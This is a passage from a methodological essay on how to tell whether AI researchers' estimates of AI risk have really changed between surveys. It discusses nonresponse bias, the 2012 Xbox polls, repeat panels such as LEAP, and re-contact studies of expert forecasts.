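Researchers may have changed their risk estimates as well as their timelines, even though the overall risk estimate held steady. Some may have concluded that less time to prepare means more danger, while others were reassured by the new attention to AI safety, and these changes could have cancelled out. A change in who responded could also have offset a change in opinion, as in the two-group illustration. The timeline results don't rule out either possibility.

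The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because the measures differ in sensitivity. Grace and her colleagues produce the timeline forecast by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so every respondent's answer affects the result. The median risk estimate changes only when answers cross the middle of the distribution. A fairer comparison uses the means of the risk questions. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell by five points, while the means for the direct extinction questions barely moved. This difference is a reason to check for an effect of question order before concluding anything about researchers' beliefs.

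Between 2016 and 2022, the pattern was almost the reverse. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year, from 2061 to 2060, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose from 9% to 14%. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research "much more" priority rose from 14% to 33%, and was 34% in 2023. Timelines and attitudes to risk can evidently move separately, so a change in one is weak evidence about the other.

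The most informative items to compare are facts that respondents can't revise, such as the year they started their PhD or the country where they took their first degree. If these differ noticeably between two samples, either the population or people's willingness to answer must have changed. If they match, a large shift in the mix of respondents is less likely, though the samples may still differ in ways the questionnaire doesn't cover.

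## Testing whether the mix of people willing to answer has changed

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take ESPAI didn't respond. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results have nonresponse bias, which reweighting may not remove. When comparing waves, it matters most whether this bias has changed.

### How large the bias is

Suppose that each person in the population has a risk estimate *y* and a probability *r* of answering if invited. People with a higher *r* are more likely to be among the respondents, so in a large survey the respondents' mean is the average of *r* × *y* divided by the average of *r*. Subtracting the population's true mean gives

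bias = Cov(*r*, *y*) / *r̄*

Here *r̄* is the average response rate, and Cov(*r*, *y*) is the covariance between willingness to answer and opinion. The covariance is the average of *r* × *y* minus the product of the averages of *r* and *y*. If willingness is unrelated to opinion, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, however few people respond.

Suppose half the population puts the risk at 2% and the other half at 20%. In the first wave, everyone has a 16% chance of answering, and the mean estimate is 11%. In the second wave, the more worried half answers at a rate of 20% and the other half at 12%. The average of *r* × *y* is now (0.20 × 20 + 0.12 × 2) / 2 = 2.12, and the product of the averages is 0.16 × 11 = 1.76. Dividing the difference by the average response rate gives a bias of 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25 percentage points. The published mean therefore rises to 13.25% although nobody has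 changed their mind. The overall response rate is 16% in both waves, so an analyst who checked only that rate would miss the problem.

If the worried half of the population had a response rate of 20% and the rest had one of 12% in both waves, both surveys would have reported a mean of 13.25%. That mean would have been wrong, but the surveys would have correctly shown no change. The same holds if both groups' response rates halve between waves, because the bias depends on the ratio between them. If opinions change but the ratio stays constant, the bias still cancels almost completely when the two waves are compared. For example, if the worried group grows from 50% to 60% of the population, the true mean rises by 1.8 points and the published mean by 1.6.

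### How unequal would response have to become?

Analysts rarely know how willingness to answer relates to opinion. They can, however, calculate how unequal response would have to become to produce an observed change, and then judge whether that is plausible. For the population in the illustration, starting from equal response, the answers are:

| Rise in the published mean | How many times as likely the worried half must be to answer |
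|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.25 |
| 2 points | 1.57 |
| 3 points | 2.0 |
| 4 points | 2.6 |

The test is simpler for the share of respondents at or above a threshold, such as 10%. The odds are the share at or above the threshold divided by the share below it. The odds among respondents equal the odds in the population times the response rate of people at or above the threshold divided by the response rate of people below it. If nobody's opinion has changed, dividing the second wave's odds by the first wave's gives the factor by which this ratio of response rates must have changed. The analyst can calculate that factor without knowing the true share or either group's response rate.

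### The Xbox polls of 2012

The apparent surge to Romney in 2012 is the clearest example of a false trend. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Andrew Gelman, Sharad Goel, Douglas Rivers and David Rothschild examine it with three kinds of survey.

In mid-September 2012, Obama led Romney by 51% to 42% among registered voters in a Pew survey. After the first debate on 3 October, the next Pew survey had them tied at 46%. But the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, had risen from 32% to 37%. Past votes can't change, so either people's memories had shifted or the mix of people answering had changed. It was impossible to tell which, because Pew had interviewed a separate sample for each survey.

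The Xbox survey could distinguish between these explanations. Xbox users could answer a few questions each day from the console's home page, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews over 45 days. On their first visit, they recorded their demographic details, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The researchers analysed the 83,283 users who had answered at least once before the debate.

These users were 93% male and mostly under 30, so the researchers sorted them into thousands of cells by age, sex, race, education and state. They estimated opinion in each cell with a statistical model that also used data from similar cells, then weighted the cells to match the 2008 electorate. With this adjustment alone, Obama's support dropped by six points in the four days after the debate, about as much as in media polls. When the researchers added party, ideology and past vote to the cells, the drop shrank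 to two or three points. They had recorded these answers before the debate, so later changes in party could not distort the adjustment.

The researchers also followed the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before the debate and the week after it, and estimated that about 3% of voters changed their choice. Only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% from Romney to Obama.

A third survey had little nonresponse. The RAND Corporation paid a fixed panel of 3,666 people two dollars per interview, and about 80% responded each time. Among supporters of the two main candidates, Obama's share never fell below 51% in this panel, while in Pew's surveys it fell from 55% to 48%.

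Party loyalty made American voters unusually unlikely to change their minds. Opinions about AI risk are probably less settled, so real changes of opinion may account for more of the shift in an AI survey than they did in 2012. The 2012 remedy is also harder to use in AI surveys, because it relied on attitudes that the researchers had already recorded for the same people, and ESPAI's organisers have no such record for a newly drawn sample.

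### Do worried researchers answer ESPAI more often?

Several critics suspect that people who respond differ from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation. She speculates that respondents tend to have less email to deal with or to be "keen to have their voices heard", and therefore to be more junior. She also objects to the choice of population, because the organisers don't invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences.

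AI Impacts accepts part of the criticism, saying in its FAQ that people who work professionally on reducing extinction risk from AI are probably more likely to take part. It reports that a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited, but argues that there are too few such professionals to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and most safety specialists would presumably choose that answer.

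The invitation also gives people little chance to decide whether to respond based on their views about AI risk, because it describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. But recipients can still recognise the organisers' names or follow links to earlier surveys. In 2022 AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Whichever logos recipients saw, between 8% and 9% responded before reminders. AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment, because it was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

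Few people left once they had seen the questions. About 15% of those who looked at the 2023 questions answered none of them, and extinction is first mentioned on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

The organisers' best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. People who have barely considered the issue are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so this is a good reply to the claim that committed campaigners produced the result. There could still be a milder bias if slightly uneasy people are slightly more willing to answer than unconcerned people.

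Grace and colleagues also looked for differences directly by searching public sources for details about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The citation result supports Mitchell's guess about seniority.

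These gaps in response rates probably have little effect on the median. Risk estimates differ little by sector or seniority, and only about one in ten of the people sampled were women. Graduates of Asian universities give higher estimates, so their lower response rate would make the published figures too low.

The sensitivity test shows that AI Impacts is too confident when it treats the median as almost immune to nonresponse. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, which is 1.37 times as many as gave a lower probability. If they were more than 1.37 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true median among the people invited would be below 5%. The response-rate gaps for industry and for highly cited authors are larger than that. However, a gap that depends on opinion should be smaller when the invitation conceals the topic, and the true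 median is unlikely to be far below 5%.

#### Evidence about the level and evidence about change

Most of this evidence addresses the level of the estimates in a single wave:

| Evidence | Level in 2023 | Change between waves |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation that doesn't mention risk | Makes a large bias less likely | Helps only if recipients are no more likely than before to recognise the survey |
| 95% completion | Leaves little room for bias from people dropping out | Raises a concern, because only 73% finished in 2022 |
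| 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject | Makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result | No help without the same calculation for 2022 |
| Response gaps by gender, region, sector and citations | Suggest small biases | No help without the same measurements in another wave |

AI Impacts argues that if recognition of its name had attracted worried people to the survey, the median for an extremely bad outcome should have risen between 2016, when few researchers had heard of the organisation, and 2023. The median was the same in both years. But it could also have stayed the same if recognition had attracted worried people while researchers in general became less worried, so the stable median doesn't establish that the bias was stable.

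The sensitivity test also applies to the largest change in ESPAI's risk answers, the fall from 48% to 38% in the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The odds fell from 0.92 to 0.61, a factor of 0.66. If nobody changed their mind, researchers with high estimates must have become a third less willing to answer, relative to their colleagues, within fourteen months. The gender and industry gaps are about as large, but they are probably long-standing, and this one would have had to appear suddenly.

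Unfinished questionnaires could have produced some of the fall. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. About 268 of the 559 (48%) gave at least 10%. If the other 179 would all have seen the question had they continued, and 30% of them would have given at least 10%, the 2022 figure would have been 44%, and two-fifths of the fall would disappear. The whole fall would disappear only if no more than about 12 of the 179 would have given such an answer, which is hard to believe.

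The direct extinction questions offer a further check. If worried people were overrepresented in 2022, the answers to those questions should have been higher too, especially because the questions came at the end, after most dropouts had left. If people who answer below 10% average 2%, a one-third difference in willingness to answer would imply a 2022 mean of about 19% on the broad version of the question. The actual mean was 15.7%, roughly two standard errors lower. Changes in who was willing to answer therefore probably explain only part of the fall. The new questions that AI Impacts placed earlier in the 2023 survey remain a good candidate for explaining the rest.

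#### A survey with a lower response rate

AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate with 4% for a survey of AI researchers by a team at University College London. The team first reported its results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more fully. In summer 2024 the team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers with AI papers on a large preprint server, and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The analysis included 4,260 and excluded anyone who had not ticked the consent box.

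The 4% includes only the answers that the team analysed, while ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who answered any question. O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share who started the survey. If we count only completed questionnaires, the response rates are 14% for ESPAI and 5% for the London survey, a smaller gap than AI Impacts suggests.

With a low response rate, the people who answer can differ more from everyone invited, but this doesn't prove that a survey is biased, since the bias depends on how response relates to opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection occurred, and they don't report a comparison with nonrespondents like the one in ESPAI. They sent invitations only once, so their results alone can't show a trend.

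The London results don't extend ESPAI's series either, because the questions differ. Only 3% of the London respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% probability and still worry most about misinformation. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 86% of those asked said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

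### Polls that respondents select themselves into

When a survey has an open invitation, its response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. This affects two long-running surveys of communities that follow AI risk closely. LessWrong, a forum known for its discussions of AI, invites its readers to take a community survey. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveys the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It distributes the survey through newsletters, websites and local groups.

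A change in publicity can shift the results of such a survey. In an invented example, 70% of respondents come from a forum whose users average a risk estimate of 20%, and 30% come from a newsletter whose readers average 5%. The mean is 15.5%. If the newsletter promotes the next survey more heavily and supplies half of the respondents, the mean drops to 12.5%, although neither group's average has changed. Organisers can detect this by giving each outlet its own link and holding the mix of outlets constant when they compare results. This method can't detect whether a different kind of forum user has started to respond.

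Linking people's answers across waves gives stronger evidence. Organisers can do this by asking for an email address or a code that each person can reconstruct at the next wave. Even asking whether someone took the previous survey helps, because organisers can then compare returning and new respondents. If both groups give similar estimates, a shift between waves is less likely to be due to a change in who answered.

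Even when an open survey links each person's answers across rounds, the linked answers come only from people who chose to return. Someone who stops worrying about AI may also stop reading the forum that advertises the survey, and so never see the next invitation. The remaining respondents could then be as worried as before, or more so, even though many of the original group had lowered their estimates of the risk.

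In a February 2026 survey by the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, AI safety leaders who attended estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. These figures include only people who were invited, attended, answered and agreed to publication, and worry about AI makes at least the first two more likely. Some attendees answered after reading memos that others had written for the event.

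As with the Harvard audience, the gap between this median and ESPAI's 5% isn't evidence that estimates rose over time, because the summit's guests would probably have given high estimates in 2023 too.

A second summit survey would ask the same question of a similar audience, but a modest change would still be hard to interpret. The estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, so even if the organisers drew 59 people at random from an unchanging pool each time, the two means could easily differ by eight points. A different guest list adds to the uncertainty. If 40% of the respondents were new, and their average estimate was 12.5 points higher than that of the people they replaced, that would be enough to raise the overall mean by five points. A gap of that size wouldn't be surprising, since the middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%.

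### Surges of public attention

Willingness to answer is most likely to change when a subject is in the news. *Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022), a blog post about the history of this idea, quotes what Palko wrote during the 2012 campaign. He said that the effect on response was larger among more intense supporters and that the other side reacted in the opposite way. He also described a feedback loop in which a candidate's rise in the polls made that candidate's supporters happier and more likely to respond, while the other candidate's supporters responded less.

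AI risk received a surge of attention in 2023, when many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of advanced AI, and another in September 2026. Such surges could make worried researchers more willing to answer a survey, and reports of rising concern could then encourage more of them to respond. But researchers who dislike the attention may also answer to put their view on record, or they may refuse. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined ESPAI a link to explain why. Only 12 did so, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

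The public letters appeared between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the only ESPAI comparison that spans one of these surges. The share of respondents with high estimates fell on the overall-impact question, and answers to the direct extinction questions barely changed, whereas the simplest prediction is a rise. If the publicity attracted worried researchers, something else must have offset their effect.

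Timing can help identify a temporary change in who answers. In the Xbox survey, Democrats had returned to their earlier level of participation by the third debate, less than three weeks after the first. If a survey taken just after September 2026 showed higher risk estimates, its organisers could repeat it a few months later to see whether the rise lasted. But real alarm fades too, so they would also need to ask about past behaviour, such as whether respondents had signed one of the 2023 letters. If the share of signatories rose and fell with the risk estimates, a change in who was answering would be the more likely explanation.

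Randomising payments would measure the bias more directly. At the start of the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Comparing the two groups' answers from before that extension would show whether people who needed payment held different views from those who answered for free. The comparison would be imprecise, because each group had only about 1,000 addresses. AI Impacts has suggested offering some people much more than $50 to measure this bias. If it did so in every wave with a larger group, it could estimate both the size of the bias and how it was changing.

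## Asking the same people again

Researchers who survey the same people twice can directly measure how much each person's answer changed. Turnover in the sample can't cause that change, but mistakes in matching people, altered questions and random variation in answers still can.

### Measuring each person's change

The organisers first have to link each person's answers across surveys. An account or a stored identifier is the most reliable way to do this, and facts that shouldn't change, such as the year someone began a PhD, help catch errors. Wrong links matter because the answers of two unrelated people can look like one person's large change of mind. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8, and the organisers link a tenth of the respondents to the wrong person at random, the correlation in the data drops to 0.72 and the spread of individual changes looks 18%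 wider than it is.

Each person also needs to see the same question in the same format both times. Someone who answered the broad extinction question in one wave and the loss-of-control version in the next might give a higher figure without having changed their mind. When a survey assigns versions at random, as ESPAI does, the organisers need to record which version each person saw and use it again.

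The analyst can then calculate the changes. Here is an invented example with six people:

| Person | First estimate | Second estimate | Change in points | Second estimate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | +1 | 2.0 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 5% | 3% | −2 | 0.6 |
| D | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| E | 10% | 5% | −5 | 0.5 |
| F | 20% | 50% | +30 | 2.5 |

The mean estimate rose from 8.5% to 12.5%, but two people raised their estimates, two lowered them and two left them unchanged, so the median change is zero. Without person F, the mean would have fallen. The average change alone hides this, so a good report also gives the median change and the shares of people whose estimates rose or fell by more than a stated amount.

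The last column matters because AI risk estimates range from tiny fractions of a percent to more than half. Person A's estimate doubled, a substantial change of view, but this adds only one point to the total. Ratios make such changes visible, though they exaggerate small differences near zero and don't work for people who answer 0%. It is best to report both the ratio and the change in percentage points.

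Finally, the analyst compares the matched respondents' first answers with those of people who didn't return, to see whether the two groups started out alike. The analyst also compares the matched respondents' average change with the change in the full samples, to see whether turnover, or a difference in what these two groups were asked, affected the published figure. Neither comparison shows how the views of people who didn't return have changed since.

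### Why pairing makes the result more precise

Let σ be the standard deviation of people's estimates, and assume that it is the same in both waves. If researchers survey two separate samples of *n* people, the standard error of the difference between the means is σ√(2/*n*). If they survey the same *n* people twice, the variance of the individual changes is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. The standard error of the average change is then

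σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*)

Asking the same people again improves the estimate of change because lasting differences between people cancel when the analyst subtracts one wave from the other. For example, one respondent may always answer around 1% and another around 40%. With separate samples, each wave's average would depend on how many people of each kind it happened to include.

| Correlation between a person's two answers | Standard error compared with separate samples | People needed in each separate sample to match 100 people surveyed twice |
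|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 200 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 1,000 |

It isn't clear which row applies to AI risk estimates. The economists' inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 after one year, close to the second row. Guesses about extinction might vary more between surveys, or they might vary less because people who have taken a public position on AI risk tend to stick to it.

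On ESPAI's broad extinction question, the estimated change between 2022 and 2023 has a margin of error of about ±3.8 points. If AI Impacts had been able to resurvey the 149 people who answered in 2022, and their answers in the two years had a correlation of 0.75, the margin would have been about ±2.5 points, even without the 1,321 people who answered in 2023. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would have shrunk only slightly, to about ±3.6 points.

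### How many people a panel needs

Before interpreting a panel's result, it helps to know how small a change the panel could have detected. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if a real change of a given size occurred. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the smallest average change that meets this standard is about

2.8 × (standard deviation of individual changes) / √*n*

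The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the significance threshold, and 0.84, from the required power. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Matched respondents | Detectable average change, in standard deviations of individual change | The same in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| 49 | 0.40 | 6.0 |
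| 264 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.3 |

A panel of 49 people could easily miss a five-point rise in the average AI risk estimate, which would be a large change in a group whose median is 5%. A non-significant result from such a panel is therefore weak evidence that nobody's views changed.

The share of people who revised their estimates is also uncertain in a small panel. If 15% of 264 matched respondents raised their estimates by more than some threshold, the margin of error is about four percentage points. With 49 respondents, it is about ten.

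These calculations cover only sampling error. A panel of any size can still give distorted results because some people drop out, extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones, and taking the survey once can affect later answers.

### The 2019 re-contact study

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) were, as far as they knew, the first to survey the same AI experts twice about AI progress. In autumn 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and the researchers could match 49 who had answered the timeline question in the same format both times. They also surveyed a new sample of authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences.

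The table shows the date by which each group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, or of human-level machine intelligence for the new sample. The last two columns convert the dates into years from the survey, because a forecaster who always says "in 40 years" gives a later date in each new survey.

| | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2019 | Years away in 2016 | Years away in 2019 |
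|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 matched respondents | 2062 | 2076 | 46 | 57 |
| Full samples | 2058 | 2060 | 42 | 41 |

The full samples suggest that researchers' timelines hardly changed, but the matched respondents moved their date 14 years later. If both results are right, researchers who were already active in 2016 had become more sceptical about rapid progress, and newcomers with shorter timelines offset this shift in the overall figure.

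#### Why the change was not significant

With so few people, chance could have produced the shift. Zhang and colleagues used two statistical tests to compare the matched respondents' combined forecasts from the two years, and got p-values of 0.10 and 0.11. If there had been no real change, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten.

The two question formats also gave conflicting results. Of the 49 people, 22 gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist within a fixed number of years. Their median probability for the next 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and a test of this group's answers gave a p-value of 0.026. The other 27 gave the number of years until the probability reached a fixed level. Their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, so their date moved slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059, and the p-value was 0.86.

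If researchers in general had become more sceptical, both groups should have given later dates. Testing two groups also makes it more likely that one will show a striking result by chance. A simple correction for this doubles the smaller p-value to 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The second group's answers also show how a change in means can misleadingly suggest that a group's timelines have collapsed. The mean wait fell from 453 years to 125 for a 50% chance, and from 11,315 years to 625 for a 90% chance. One person answering 300,000 years in 2016 would be enough to produce the 11,315-year mean, and a less extreme answer from the same person in 2019 would account for nearly all of its fall.

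#### What changed besides the people

Zhang and colleagues gave the matched respondents the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task that human workers do. They gave the new sample one under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The new definition is easier to meet, so respondents given it should forecast earlier dates.

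This change doesn't affect the comparison between the 49 people's earlier and later answers, but it undermines the comparison with the full samples. If the new sample had received the 2016 definition, its predicted date might well have been later than 2060, and the gap between newcomers and returning researchers would have been smaller. The surveyors could have measured the effect by giving a random half of the new sample the old definition.

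The people who returned also differed somewhat from those who didn't. Only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect advanced AI sooner, which may be why the matched respondents' date was already four years later than the full sample's in 2016. This difference can't explain why the same people moved their date by another 14 years, but it makes assuming that the researchers who didn't reply had moved in the same way risky.

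Answers to a changed question can still be useful. In the 2016 survey, respondents estimated when specific achievements, such as an AI system writing a bestselling novel, would be feasible. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when someone would achieve them and announce it publicly, which can't happen before they are feasible. They point out that a later date in 2019 could come from the new wording, but an earlier date must come from different beliefs. For the new sample, 13 of the 18 dates moved earlier. Among the matched respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the dates moved later, so their answers don't show whether they had changed their minds.

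#### What the matched respondents said about risk

Both surveys included the overall-impact question. Zhang and colleagues give the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019, only for the full samples. For the 68 people they could match on this question, they report a combined score in their supplement. The score weights each outcome by its probability, counting an extremely good one as +2, a neutral one as 0 and an extremely bad one as −2.

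Among people who answered both surveys, the average score was almost unchanged between 2016 and 2019, moving by −0.006 with a standard error of 0.092. Across all responses, it rose by 0.090. This slight rise in optimism may have come from newcomers, but the difference between the two figures is small enough to be chance.

The score can stay stable while individuals' views change. A standard error of 0.092 with 68 people implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.76. If the changes followed a bell curve, around half of these people moved by more than half a point, which is half the distance between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good". These changes almost entirely cancelled out, and much of the movement may have been noise.

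The score is also too coarse to reveal a change in extinction estimates. If someone lowers their probability of an extremely bad outcome from 5% to 2%, their score rises by between 0.03 and 0.12, depending on which outcome gains the three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the matched respondents runs from about −0.19 to +0.18, so an average change of that size would be undetectable. The researchers have the individual answers and could publish the matched change in the probability of the worst outcome. Both surveys took place before the language models of the 2020s, so that figure would not show how views have changed since then.

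### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a much larger attempt to follow the same experts. Its monthly surveys of a standing panel began in June 2025. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

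The organisers looked for the kind of experts policymakers would consult, rather than drawing at random from everyone who works on AI. They used sources such as citation rankings, conference papers, staff lists and *TIME*'s lists of influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than most opinion polls take.

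People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded to the first wave, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for these differences and report that this barely changes the results. Even after reweighting, panel members could differ from the people who declined in how readily they change their minds.

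#### The first repeated question

The Forecasting Research Institute said when it launched LEAP that it planned to repeat many questions to track how members' views changed. It first did so in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, with a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040. Members divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 covers changes comparable to the rise of humans.

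Each person's probabilities give an expected level. Someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 9, for example, has an expected level of 8. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both waves, at least two-thirds of those who could have done so. It also reports the change for members of the public:

| Group | Expected level, mid-2025 | Expected level, April–May 2026 | Change |
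|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Among the 264 participants, that is about 40 large upward revisions and 29 large downward ones. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so the large revisions alone don't show that upward changes were more common.

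The average change is stronger evidence because it uses everyone's answers. If the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. With at least 204 matched experts, the standard error of their average change is then about 0.06, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a rise of 0.20. The superforecasters' rise is larger but comes from at most 60 people. The published summary doesn't show whether these rises came from many small increases or a few very large ones.

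The full samples moved in the same direction. In the first wave, the average expert gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century and a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium. By Wave 8, these figures had risen to 70% and 35%. Turnover therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the published trend much.

This is good evidence that over those nine months some LEAP members came to expect a greater impact from AI, but it isn't evidence that they raised their AI risk estimates, because the scale measures the size of AI's effects and not whether they are good or bad. A person who expects AI to end most diseases and one who expects it to end humanity could both choose level 10. In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, so evidently many of those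 who expect a large impact expect a good one.

#### A baseline for AI risk estimates

LEAP asked about catastrophe in its next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the members' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The organisers asked for separate estimates under different assumptions about how quickly AI progresses by 2030. The median expert answered:

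| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

LEAP collected these answers before the surge of public attention to AI risk in September 2026, so asking the same experts again could show how individuals responded to it. With about 264 matched respondents, the organisers could detect an average change of a sixth of a standard deviation. Publishing the distribution of individual changes would be more informative than publishing a new median.

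The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, from June and July 2026, which dealt with AI's possible benefits. The institute reports no repeat of the catastrophe question, so LEAP's published risk estimates still come from a single measurement.

A repeat survey would also need to ask members how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that a member puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If they see a 25% chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate is 4% (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10). If they later raise that chance to 50%, their overall estimate rises to 6%. Their conditional answers stay the same, so an analyst who compared only those would miss the change.

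#### The dispute over predicted vote shares

LEAP's first wave included a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, but its answers can't supply the missing probabilities. The organisers asked members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues initially presented as the chance of rapid progress.

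Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One member might be almost certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. Both could answer 23%, although the first thinks it almost impossible that most of the panel will choose "rapid". A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising both its report and the post, and credited the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the error.

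The distinction also matters for measuring change. If the average answer rose to 30% in a later wave, members might have come to expect faster progress, or they might only have changed their view of how other members would judge it. The question about AI's impact by 2040 doesn't have this problem, because it asked for the probability of each level. In Wave 8, LEAP also asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. That answer is a probability, but it still depends partly on what members expect their colleagues to think.

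### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already collected AI risk estimates from named forecasters in 2022, when 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They spent four months working in teams to estimate the probability of various catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last updates on 31 October, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tournament is an unusually good record of what identifiable people believed just before public interest in AI surged.

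Many of the participants answered another survey between November 2022 and February 2023. It repeated one tournament question related to AI, about the probability that world economic output will exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Growth that fast is one definition of transformative AI. Rose Hadshar compares the median answers in a post written with the institute. The number of people is in brackets.

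| Group | Tournament | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| Experts on AI | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

Experts seem to have sharply lowered their estimates just as ChatGPT came out, but new respondents could account for the entire fall. To make the comparison fair, Hadshar included only those tournament forecasters who also answered the later survey. This removes people who left, but keeps people who had no earlier forecast to compare. At least 48 of the 58 experts in the later survey had not answered this question in the tournament. A matched comparison would include only the experts who answered both times, and there are at most ten of them, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

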